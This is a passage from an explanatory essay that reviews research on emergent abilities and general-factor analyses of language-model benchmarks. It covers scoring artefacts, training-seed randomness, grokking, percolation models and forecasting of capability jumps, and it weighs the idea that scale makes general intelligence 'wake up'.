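A defender of scale can answer that a history of development is only one of the ways a system may become integrated. In one sense this must be true, because a developer can copy a trained network, and the copy is exactly as integrated as the original without having been trained itself. So a history of development can't be part of what integration is, though it might still be the only practical way to produce an integrated system in the first place.

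Whether networks trained in different ways end up alike seems to depend on how their training differs. Rohde and Plaut's networks, and the common phases that Elgaar and Amiri observed, suggest that ordinary training can often make up for a different order of material. But when Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) trained an image classifier on blurred pictures for too long before switching to sharp ones, it never caught up, however long training continued. Starting with upside-down pictures did no such harm, presumably because the network could keep the fine detail it had learned and only had to rearrange it. Two networks can also draw the same picture while one has an orderly internal structure and the other a fractured one, depending on how each was produced.

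Most of the experiments on order measured loss or benchmark scores, not integration. For a better test, researchers could train several networks of the same design on the same text, with the same amount of computation, and vary only the order of the text or the way the network grows. They would continue until the networks predicted text equally well, then teach each one that a certain bridge had closed and check whether its routes, arrival times and excuses changed to fit. If some histories reliably led to more of these changes, and further training on shuffled text didn't remove the difference, that would strongly support the developmental view. If the difference disappeared with more training or in larger models, a good history would save computation, but scaling could produce integration without it.

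## Whether there is a single general intelligence

The wake-up hypothesis and most of its rivals assume that general intelligence is a single thing that a system can reach. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). Building on an argument by the philosopher Susan Schneider, they object to picturing AI progress as movement along a line from below human level to above it. They take general intelligence to be the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and they think reducing that ability to a single number requires arbitrary choices.

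Suppose one system scores 90 on legal questions and 30 on planning a house move, while another scores 60 on both. Both average 60 if the two tasks count equally. The first system's average rises to 70 if law counts double and falls to 50 if planning does, while the second's stays at 60. Which system ranks higher therefore depends on the weights, and nothing about the two systems determines which weights are right.

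The problem is milder among people, because human abilities usually come in familiar combinations. Someone who can explain a difficult contract can nearly always count the people in a photograph. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have "strange intelligence", with both superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within one subject. A foolish mistake would then not prove that a system lacks outstanding general ability, and a high IQ test score would be weak evidence of what else it could do.

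If there is no single general intelligence, there is no single level at which a system becomes generally intelligent. But abilities could still combine, because a system that is brilliant at law and poor at planning might use each ability to correct the other. The argument against a single general intelligence is about the breadth of a system's abilities, and it has little bearing on whether they work together.

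### Doing more with less

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) sets a standard closer to integration. It distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, and it uses "emergent" more strictly than most AI researchers, who apply it to abilities that appear unexpectedly in larger models. In complex systems science, emergence means that a simpler description of a system becomes possible. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and total mass, without following every molecule. Under the paper's definition, a model has an emergent capability only if it performs a task well and has formed a simplified internal representation that helps it do so, but the improvement need not be sudden.

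Emergent intelligence also requires the system to use such simplified representations to solve a broad range of problems, which people often do by analogy. The three researchers give the example of the inverse square law. A student who knows that gravity falls to a quarter of its strength at twice the distance can apply the same idea to electric charge or to sound spreading out from a source. One idea explains many things with little modification, which they call doing "more with less".

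A calculator is capable without being intelligent. It has efficient methods for many kinds of sums, but it can't draw an analogy between two of them or adapt one into something new. A gifted mathematician is often worse at sums but much better at drawing analogies. Krakauer and colleagues think language models have at best shown emergent capabilities, many of which may exceed those of people. They consider intelligence in these models unproven so far, and they see little reason to expect it while developers keep training the models towards benchmarks.

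By this standard, adding abilities would never be enough, because the abilities would also have to draw on a modest set of shared ideas. This clarifies what scaling would have to produce for the wake-up hypothesis to be true, though Krakauer and colleagues don't predict that it will.

### An archipelago of experts

The philosopher Daniel Kilov thinks this standard would exclude most human thought. In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) argues that people mostly solve problems by recognising patterns they have met before in the same field, and that experts simply know far more of these patterns. He suggests that AGI might be an "archipelago of experts", a huge number of specialised skills with few connections between them. He reasons that if human expertise counts as intelligence despite being narrow, an artificial system built from millions of narrow modules should count too.

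Part of his evidence is an experiment that the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published in 1980. They asked people how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays, when rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they do harm only where they meet.

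Before trying the medical problem, the participants read a story about a general attacking a fortress. Every road to it had mines that would explode under a large force, so the general split his army into small groups, sent them along different roads, and had them arrive together. The story contains the solution to the medical problem, but when Gick and Holyoak presented it as part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 people solved the problem, and perhaps only one of them had noticed the connection. In another experiment, they told people to use the story as a hint, and everyone found the solution.

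Kilov reports that studies of experts support the same conclusion. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart cases. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but most of this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. When researchers arbitrarily changed the rules of bridge, the best players had the most trouble adapting. On this account, experts may look flexible only because they have seen many times the situations that seem new to an observer.

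The fortress experiment supports only part of this. The participants had the knowledge they needed and failed to use it, much like the toddlers in the room with the blue wall. But a one-sentence hint from the experimenter was enough for them to connect a military story to a medical problem. Isolated modules could not have made that connection even with the hint. People seem able to link distant pieces of knowledge, although they often don't notice when they should. Kilov himself accepts that some ideas do transfer between fields, as the inverse square law did within physics.

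The archipelago metaphor describes experts' knowledge better than it describes how they acquired it. The same young person could train as a neurologist, an accountant or a bridge player, so something must be able to produce expertise in any of these fields. François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which places the general part of intelligence in this ability to gain expertise.

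If AGI can be an archipelago, nothing has to "wake up", because developers could simply keep adding islands.

### The claim that general intelligence has already arrived

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to computer science, argue that current models already have general intelligence. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, they define it as sufficient breadth and depth of ability. They say a system doesn't have to be perfect or know everything, since no person is perfect or knows everything. It also doesn't have to think as people do, since an intelligent alien wouldn't.

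They compare the evidence for intelligence in AI with the evidence people accept for intelligence in one another. People judge a colleague's intelligence by conversation and by performance on a variety of problems, without inspecting the colleague's brain, and language models now do well on both. In a 2025 version of Turing's test, judges who chatted with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time, although the experimenters had told it to adopt a particular persona.

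Chen and colleagues disagree with Chilson and Schwitzgebel less than their papers' titles suggest. Both groups accept that a system can be generally intelligent and still make mistakes that few people would make. They disagree about whether "general" marks a standard that a system can meet. Chen and colleagues think it does and that models have met it. If they are right, AGI arrived without a recognisable moment of transition, and people are still arguing about whether it happened.

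Their comparison with people has a weakness. When a person answers a hard legal question well, an employer can infer a good deal about what else that person can do, because human abilities come in familiar combinations. An employer can infer less from the same answer by a model. How much less depends partly on whether models that do well on one kind of test also do well on the others, which researchers have measured.

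### How a general factor is calculated

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that a single underlying ability, which he called *g*, explained the pattern. Researchers now apply the same methods to AI, treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

One common method is principal component analysis. The researcher first rescales each test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Each component is a weighted sum of these scores, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The first component is the sum that varies most across the models. Each later component is the sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with all earlier components, until there are as many components as tests.

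Take four tests, each of which correlates with every other at 0.90. The total variance is 4, one unit per test. No test stands out, so the best weights are equal, at ½ each. The variance of the first component is the sum of the four variances and the six correlations, each counted twice, multiplied by the square of the weight:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 \left(4 + 12 \times 0.90\right) = 3.7.$$

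The first component therefore explains 3.7/4, or 92.5 percent, of the variance, and the other three explain 2.5 percent each. A single number per model captures nearly all the differences between the models on these tests.

For $k$ tests that all correlate at $r$, the share is

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}.$$

If the correlations differ, putting their average into this formula gives the smallest share of the variance that the first component could have. Even if the tests are completely unrelated, the formula gives the first component 25 percent of the variance with four tests and about 8 percent with twelve. In a small sample, chance raises this share further.

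### The early result

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) was one of the first large studies of this kind. In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the 3,862 models there were near copies of one another, so the researchers cut the list to 591 and compared those models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and common-sense reasoning.

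Across models, all the tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance, whereas in people it usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on the factor (the correlation was 0.54), with the largest gains below about 10 billion parameters.

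Ilić and Gignac list several reasons why the factor might be stronger in models than in people. Some of the tests had thousands of questions, which makes the scores very reliable, and models don't get tired. The tests were also less varied than a good set of intelligence tests for people. None measured spatial ability, for example. Three of the knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they were nearly the same test.

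A statistical model with only a general factor fitted the data badly, and the researchers got a good fit only after adding a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. They also left open whether the general factor reflected intelligence or achievement, in the way that a school-leaver's grades in several subjects partly reflect the quality of the school.

### A rise and a possible fall

David Krakauer, one of the three researchers who distinguished emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, later asked whether the general factor changes over time. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. One comparison uses four tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

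Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the average correlation was 0.90 and the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance, almost exactly as in the worked example. Among seven models from the following six months, the first component accounted for 80 percent. Among four models released after that, when companies had begun to train models to reason at length before answering, the average correlation was 0.43 and the first component accounted for 64 percent.

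Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation. In the earlier period, every company was scaling up the same kind of model, so the models differed mainly in scale. Later, companies used different architectures, trained some models particularly for code or long reasoning, and gave models tools. He concludes that AI is developing towards a more varied set of abilities and away from the single factor that the term "AGI" suggests.

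Four models are far too few to establish this. With so little data, a single correlation of 0.43 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.9 to 0.98. Chance can also produce a large first component. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models in the middle group to remove any relationship between the tests, the first component still explained at least 64 percent of the variance in about one shuffle in twenty. This would happen more often with four models. The 64 percent is therefore compatible with a strong general factor or with none, and Krakauer says the group is too small to test.

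A second comparison gives stronger evidence that the share fell. It adds a fifth test, of graduate-level science questions, and compares seven models from before the end of March 2024 with seven from after. The share was 92 percent in the earlier group and 77 percent in the later one. Both figures are well above what chance would produce, though the groups are still small. A second factor did not stand out from chance in either group.

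Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between abilities. After he removed the first component from the five tests, seven of the ten correlations between the leftover scores were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that improving one ability, such as knowledge, makes another, such as coding, worse. But removing the component itself creates negative correlations. The five tests have almost equal weights in it, so each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, and a model above zero on one test must be below zero on others. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

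Competition mathematics remained positively correlated with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming. This suggests that there are some real groups beneath the general factor, perhaps one of problems that need a long search for an approach and another of problems that need careful execution.

### Studies that still find one dominant factor

In 2026, other researchers found a strong general factor in larger samples. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) ran 65 models from 26 organisations on more than 109,000 questions from 163 tasks. One factor explained almost 70 percent of the variance, and up to three components were larger than chance would produce. They left out models trained specifically for long reasoning, so their result can't show whether such models weakened the factor.

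*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzes 12 benchmarks, including four that imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. The scores come from a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard on which one company, Artificial Analysis, runs every test in the same way. They cover 96 configurations, each a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. All the benchmarks correlated positively, and the first component accounted for 79 percent of the variance. No second factor was distinguishable from chance.

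| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, after September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |
| Krakauer, all periods together | 22 | 4 | 93% |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | almost 70% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

Zhu also tried to predict the scores on each of the four work-related benchmarks from the other eleven. A model's average on the others explained 77 percent of the variation. Using three factors instead of one average raised this to 81 percent. So one number does most of the work, but it misses a little that a more detailed profile would catch. (The advantage of the profile reversed with another family of prediction methods, which fitted the data less well.)

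The number of smaller factors found alongside the main one depends partly on the researcher's rule for counting them. Zhu cites a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues that found three factors in 29 models, and a 2026 study by Aviya Maimon and colleagues that found eight in 60 models. Neither number measures how many separate abilities models have.

### Why the figures differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the method. Ilić and Gignac used a statistical model with a general factor and a smaller factor, not principal components, and their 66 percent counts only what the general factor explains. For their 12 tests, which have an average correlation of 0.73, the formula above gives a first component of at least 75 percent, close to Zhu's 79.

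The first component's share of the variance also depends on the choice of tests, and is higher when the tests resemble one another. In Krakauer's data, it accounted for 90 percent of the variance on five tests across 19 models. On a set of six tests that included a harder test of general knowledge, it accounted for about 62 percent, though only nine models had taken all six. Scores on that harder test had almost no correlation with scores on programming. An estimate from four tests could easily change a great deal if the researcher replaced one of them.

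The correlation between tests also depends on how widely the models in the sample vary. Suppose a model's score on any test is the sum of a general part and a part specific to that test, and that across models the general part has a variance of 9 and the specific part a variance of 1. Any two tests then correlate at 9/10, or 0.90, and with five tests the first component accounts for 92 percent of the variance. In a group of models whose general parts are only half as spread out, the variance of the general part drops to 2.25, the correlation to 0.69, and the first component's share to 75 percent.

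This fall is slightly larger than the one from 92 to 77 percent that Krakauer found on five tests, but it happened only because the models became more alike in overall strength, with no change in how they work. Something similar may have happened in 2024, when several companies were releasing models of roughly equal quality. A sample like that of Krumdick and colleagues, which runs from models with half a billion parameters to the large commercial ones, should show a stronger factor because its models vary widely in strength.

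When a test is saturated, meaning most models get nearly every question right, the remaining differences in score come largely from badly worded questions and luck, so they don't carry over to other tests. The average score in Krakauer's five-test comparison rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two groups, so part of the fall may have come from the tests becoming too easy.

Putting several years of models into one sample has the opposite effect. It makes all the tests correlate, because models from 2025 beat models from 2023 at almost everything. When Krakauer pooled models from every period, the first component's share of the variance stayed above 90 percent throughout on the four tests. After he removed the trend over time from the five-test data, its share fell from 90 to 77 percent. Zhu made a similar adjustment but measured the first factor's share of the variance that the tests have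 in common. That share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but the uncertainty was so large that the true change might have been zero.

Together, these studies support a strong general factor among language models, probably stronger than the one among people. They don't establish that this factor has collapsed. A modest weakening since 2024 is plausible, but specialisation is only one possible cause.

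### What correlation across models leaves open

Countries that win many Olympic medals in rowing also tend to win many in swimming and cycling. A statistician could extract a general sporting factor from the medal tables, but it would reflect population and wealth, not an ability that athletes can carry from one sport to another.

AI companies differ in much the same way. A company with more money can buy more computation and better data for law, code and arithmetic, and its models may improve at all three even if the abilities are unrelated. In the example with variances of 9 and 1, the general part could be a reasoning mechanism used in every test, or it could be the company's budget. Both give correlations of 0.90 and the same first component, so no one can tell which it is from the test scores alone.

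Shared data can have the same effect. Krakauer points out that language models train on overlapping collections of internet text, and that companies also work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks. Many models also share an origin. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 4,272 models on 56 school and professional subjects and found a median correlation of 0.916 between subjects. About 98 percent of the models were variants that volunteers and smaller groups had made from a fairly small set of originals. If an original is good at both history and chemistry, most of its hundreds of variants will be too, which strengthens the correlation without adding evidence about how the two subjects are connected.

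Researchers can remove some of these shared influences. According to Zhu, a 2026 study by Ryan Kearns adjusted scores for model size, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Adjusting for release date, as Zhu and Krakauer did, removes the general improvement over the years. Neither adjustment removes the advantage a rich company has over a poor one when both release models of the same size in the same month. The adjustments may also remove too much. If larger models really do have better integrated abilities, adjusting for size removes part of the effect the researcher wanted to find.

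Psychologists have had the same argument about people for over a century. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, independent skills, and each test draws on a random 600 of them. Two tests will have about 360 skills in common, and if every skill counts equally, their scores will correlate at about 360/600, or 0.6. Every pair of tests correlates positively, so a general factor appears even though the mind contains only small skills. The mutualism model, in which separate abilities help one another grow, also produces a general factor. Kilov's archipelago could therefore show a strong general factor if the tests drew on overlapping sets of islands.

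Strange intelligence could also show a general factor. Because the analysis rescales every test to the same average, it ignores any strength or weakness that all models share. If every model scored 40 points lower at counting objects in pictures than at law, the correlation between the two tests would be the same as if they did equally well at both. Language models may therefore rank consistently against one another across tests and still have a mix of strengths and weaknesses very different from a person's.

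A weaker general factor among the leading models is also not evidence that their abilities have become less integrated. A general factor describes differences between models, so it can appear only when the models differ. If researchers tested a hundred copies of one perfectly integrated system, the only variation would come from random errors, and they would find no general factor.

If one company's model suddenly combined its abilities, it would probably score higher than its rivals on nearly every test. A model whose developers had spent more on each ability separately would affect the correlations between test scores in the same way.

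## Whether abilities jump as models grow

The dispute about sudden abilities began in earnest when Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They plotted models' scores on a task against the computation used in training. On some tasks, models of several sizes scored no better than guessing, but larger models scored well above that level. They called these abilities emergent.

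Arithmetic was one of the clearest cases of a jump. The smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The version with 13 billion parameters was the first to do clearly better. Among Google's LaMDA models, the first to do so had 68 billion.

In another test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers thought the architecture might be the cause, and suggested trying a network that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which has the same general design as GPT-3, with about eight times as much computation. PaLM scored above chance, so more scale was enough to fix the failure without changing the architecture.

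The abilities appeared at different model sizes. Writing out intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition in a model with 40 million parameters, while the word-meaning test required a model with 540 billion, which used about 28,000 times as much computation. Size was not the only factor. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice as large did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

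### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right. If a task has $n$ steps, and a model has probability $p$ of getting each step right, independently of the others, its chance of completing the task is $p^n$.

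A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 80 percent of the time completes the whole task about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent per step, 82 percent of the time. The model goes from almost always failing the task to usually completing it, while its success rate on each step rises by 19 percentage points.

An ability can seem to appear suddenly even when models improve steadily. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must be right, and a model has a 40 percent chance of a mistake at each step. If each tenfold increase in computation halves that chance, the success rate on the whole task rises from 0.004 percent to 1, 12, 36, 60 and 78 percent. On a test of 100 such tasks, the first model would almost certainly score zero, and a researcher might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

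Schaeffer and his colleagues checked this on four versions of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, scores improved smoothly as the models grew. When they kept the strict scoring but wrote many more questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the reported jumps. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts".

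The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent, which is not true of a model that can check its work. If a model gets 95 percent of steps right and then fixes half of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 97.5 percent, and its success rate on 20-step tasks rises from 36 to 60 percent. Checking is a form of integration, so integration could improve gradually and still produce a steep rise in success on long tasks of every kind.

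Smoother scores are not always better measures of ability. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi et al., 2024) gives the example of adding 10 and 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one digit wrong by one, so a digit-by-digit score rates them equally, although 22 is off by one and 11 is off by ten. Such a score can rise steadily without the model getting closer to knowing how to add. Wei and colleagues had also noticed that the models' loss improved before their scores did on six BIG-Bench tasks, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise.

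### A threshold in the training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

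On eight of the tests, including trivia, reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to, scores rose smoothly from the start. On the other four, every model stayed near chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were a set of exam questions and a set of school mathematics problems in English, and one of each in Chinese.

Du and colleagues then rescored the exams with continuous measures. One was the probability that the model gave to the right option. Another was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. A model that knows nothing does best by giving each of four options 25 percent, which produces a score of

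$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75.$$

Lower scores are better, and no model scored below 0.75 until its loss fell to the threshold of 2.2. All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't explain every case. Past the threshold, scores improved gradually, though many people would have expected a sudden jump.

### Different outcomes from the same training

Most plots of ability against size use one model at each size, because training is expensive. Training also involves chance. A number called the seed sets the network's random starting values and usually the order of its training data.

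In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers of several sizes to add long numbers. They trained 200 at each size, changing only the random seed. The training examples had up to 35 digits, and the test examples had 40. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that could handle the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not. As the networks got larger, more of them succeeded.

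Results can jump as models grow even if the odds of success change steadily. Suppose the chance that a trained model succeeds at a task is 30, 45, 60 and 75 percent at four successive sizes. The odds rise by 15 points at each step, but the most common outcome changes from failure to success between the second and third sizes. A company that trained one model at each size might see a sudden breakthrough at a size determined largely by luck.

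The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. There was also one real threshold at three layers, where some runs abruptly began to succeed, but most runs still failed until the networks were larger.

The researchers couldn't afford to train hundreds of commercial-sized models, so they took a small language model, Qwen2.5, and replaced the numbers in its last layers with random ones 80 times. They then trained each copy further on news articles mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, the copies with half a billion parameters split into two groups: some scored near zero because they failed to give a valid answer, and the rest scored around 25 percent, the level of guessing, or higher. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters scored in the higher range.

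This jump came largely from models learning to answer multiple-choice questions in the right format. A model might have gradually learned a good deal of law and history without being able to show it. This could explain part of the threshold that Du and colleagues found on exams, but it can't explain all of it, since their mathematics problems were not multiple-choice and scores on a reading test in much the same format as the exams improved smoothly.

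Chance also affects when an ability appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines this in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. The study compares ten training runs at each model size, each with a different random seed. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to continue a repeated sequence, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned to do this earlier on average, though the timing varied between runs.

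The researchers traced the change to attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the network draws on. To continue a repeated sequence, one head must record which token came before each position, and another must find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed it. Neither head is much use for this task without the other. When the researchers took the attention patterns from the first saved copy that could do the task and imposed them on the copy saved just before, the earlier copy immediately gained most of the ability. This integration was sudden, though on a very small scale.

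However, a jump in one ability did not produce jumps in others. In a further experiment, a network had to predict 16 outputs, each depending on three of 16 inputs. All the outputs followed the same kind of rule, but the network learned them in separate jumps, in a different order for each random seed.

### Gradual progress behind a sudden result

Grokking, the delayed switch from memorising examples to solving new ones, lets researchers see what happens before a jump. The best-known example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. If the clock has 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, then 100 plus 50 is 37.

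In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. The model soon got all of those training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent.

The researchers then examined how the network worked internally. It had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add them by turning. Positions are about 3.19 degrees apart, so 100 is a turn of 319 degrees and 50 is a turn of 159. Together they make 478 degrees, which is one full turn plus 118 degrees, the position of 37.

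The network does this on five circles at once, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. To add $a$ and $b$, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is roughly a weighted sum of

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right), \qquad k = 14,\ 35,\ 41,\ 42,\ 52.$$

Each cosine is 1 for the right answer. With a single circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high. For example, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets 0.998 with $k = 14$, but −0.99 with $k = 35$. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

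Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they looked for it earlier in training. They measured how well the network performed with only the five circles left, and how well it performed with only the circles removed. Both measurements changed steadily before accuracy on unseen sums rose. The network first memorised the training sums, then gradually built the general method alongside the memorised answers. Finally it lost those answers, because the training procedure penalised large parameters. Accuracy on unseen sums rose suddenly in this last stage. *A Toy Model of Universality*, a 2023 paper that extends the work to other operations, explains that the memorised answers had interfered with the general method until then.

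*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a theoretical paper from 2026, compares how such features form to a lottery that depends on the network's random starting values. This fits the finding that the random seed strongly affects other abilities.

Grokking supports Thane Ruthenis's claim that a component can form before its effects show. But researchers could follow the component's growth during the delay once they knew what to look for. They had learned this by studying a finished network, which nobody can do for an ability that no model yet has. Grokking is also an imperfect comparison for large language models. Lubana and colleagues point out that an account based on perfect memorisation is unlikely to apply when a model rarely sees the same example many times.

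### When enough parts connect

Lubana and colleagues wanted a definition of emergence closer to the one in physics, where a change such as freezing alters many properties of a substance at once. By their definition, an ability is emergent only if several tasks improve sharply at the same time and the model has just learned some structure that all those tasks depend on. Such a change is closer to the wake-up hypothesis than a jump on a single test is.

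One study trained a transformer on sentences from an artificial language that had a grammar and rules about which words go together. For example, a man can walk, but a telephone can't. After the transformer learned the grammar and these rules, its performance on several small tasks began to improve suddenly.

To explain the timing, they used percolation theory, which also describes the giant cluster in a random network. Imagine 900 things on one side and 400 properties on the other, with a link whenever the model has seen a thing and a property together. If it has seen a fraction $p$ of the 360,000 possible pairs, each thing has $400p$ links on average and each property has $900p$. Going from a thing to its properties, and from those to other things, multiplies the number reached by about $400p \times 900p$. A large cluster forms when this exceeds 1, so the critical fraction is

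$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{900 \times 400}} = \frac{1}{600}.$$

The model therefore needs to be trained on only about 600 of the 360,000 pairs before most of what it learns starts to connect. It can then use those connections to predict pairs that were not in its training data. With four times as many properties, it needs twice as many pairs, about 1,200. Lubana and colleagues report that their percolation model predicted how the point at which the jump occurs would shift when they changed the structure of the language.

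Combining skills gives a similar curve. If a task needs five skills and a model has mastered half of all skills, it will have all five about 3 percent of the time. Once it has mastered 90 percent, it will have all five about 59 percent of the time. The same calculation applies to every five-skill task, so a great many combinations could become available during one fairly short stretch of training.

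These models show how abilities could jump together. But the tasks in the artificial language all depended on one grammar that the researchers had written, and it is hard to say what single structure law, cookery and chess would all depend on. Like the formula for the giant cluster, these calculations give no timescale.

### Predicting jumps

An ability may seem to appear suddenly only because earlier measurements weren't sensitive enough to detect it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier method, PassUntil, that can measure success rates far too low to show up on an ordinary test. Researchers can then extrapolate to larger models from small ones that seem to fail completely.

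*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) found that when weaker models were given extra training on a task, the ability to do it appeared at a lower level of general capability. The more extra training the models received, the lower that level was. The researchers extended this trend back to no extra training to estimate when the ability would appear in future models. Zhao and colleagues note that this result suggests smaller models may be large enough to have an ability but see too few examples to learn it.

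In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted jumps within a single training run. The ability was the same kind of copying that Baherwani and colleagues studied, which needs two attention heads, and Howe used the formation of the first head as the warning sign. In 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds, this head formed about 975 steps before the ability appeared, or roughly 15 percent of the training run. Changes in the training loss gave only about 50 steps of warning.

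Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new networks. It predicted the right interval in all ten runs for a wider network, and in nine out of ten for a new artificial language. But in a language designed to make it fail, where the first head was useful for another purpose, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten networks that Howe had prevented from learning to copy. A combined signal, which also required early signs of copying in the network's behaviour, avoided the false alarms.

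These are small networks, the work has a single author, and the method works only with a known warning sign. Nobody has a list of the components that must form before a model can, say, run a company. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that predictions of large models' test scores remain much less reliable than predictions of their loss, partly because training after pretraining can change the scores so much. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 overview, still describes it as contested whether emergent abilities appear suddenly.

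### One ability or many at once

A jump in arithmetic is compatible with the wake-up hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because the hypothesis requires many unrelated abilities to rise together. A few reported results partly fit this pattern.

Wei and colleagues noticed that performance on several BIG-Bench tasks jumped at around the same model size. These tasks included arithmetic, unscrambling words, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, and answering questions in Persian. But the largest GPT-3 used more than 13 times as much computation as the next largest, so abilities that would have appeared at quite different points in that gap would all seem to appear together.

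In Du and colleagues' study, scores on four tests rose above chance at the same loss, which is the closest these results from real language models come to a joint jump. The English exams alone cover 57 subjects, from mathematics to law. But the four tests are two kinds of test, each in two languages, and the curves for the other eight tests did not bend at that point. If separate abilities had combined into something general, reading comprehension and common sense should have benefited as well.

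The copying mechanism is a better candidate for a single change that helps with many tasks. It contributes to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Lubana and colleagues count in-context learning as emergent in their stricter sense because several tasks improve in parallel. When Howe examined published Pythia models, copying appeared after about two billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the way through training, even in a model with only 70 million parameters. So a mechanism that helps with many tasks can appear abruptly, but the models that had it were still very far from general intelligence.

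There is also evidence that closely related abilities can arrive separately. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports that small models that had to recall a sequence they had seen earlier learned to continue it when their loss was a little above 0.1, but learned to restart it correctly only at about 0.065. Both thresholds were nearly the same across model sizes.

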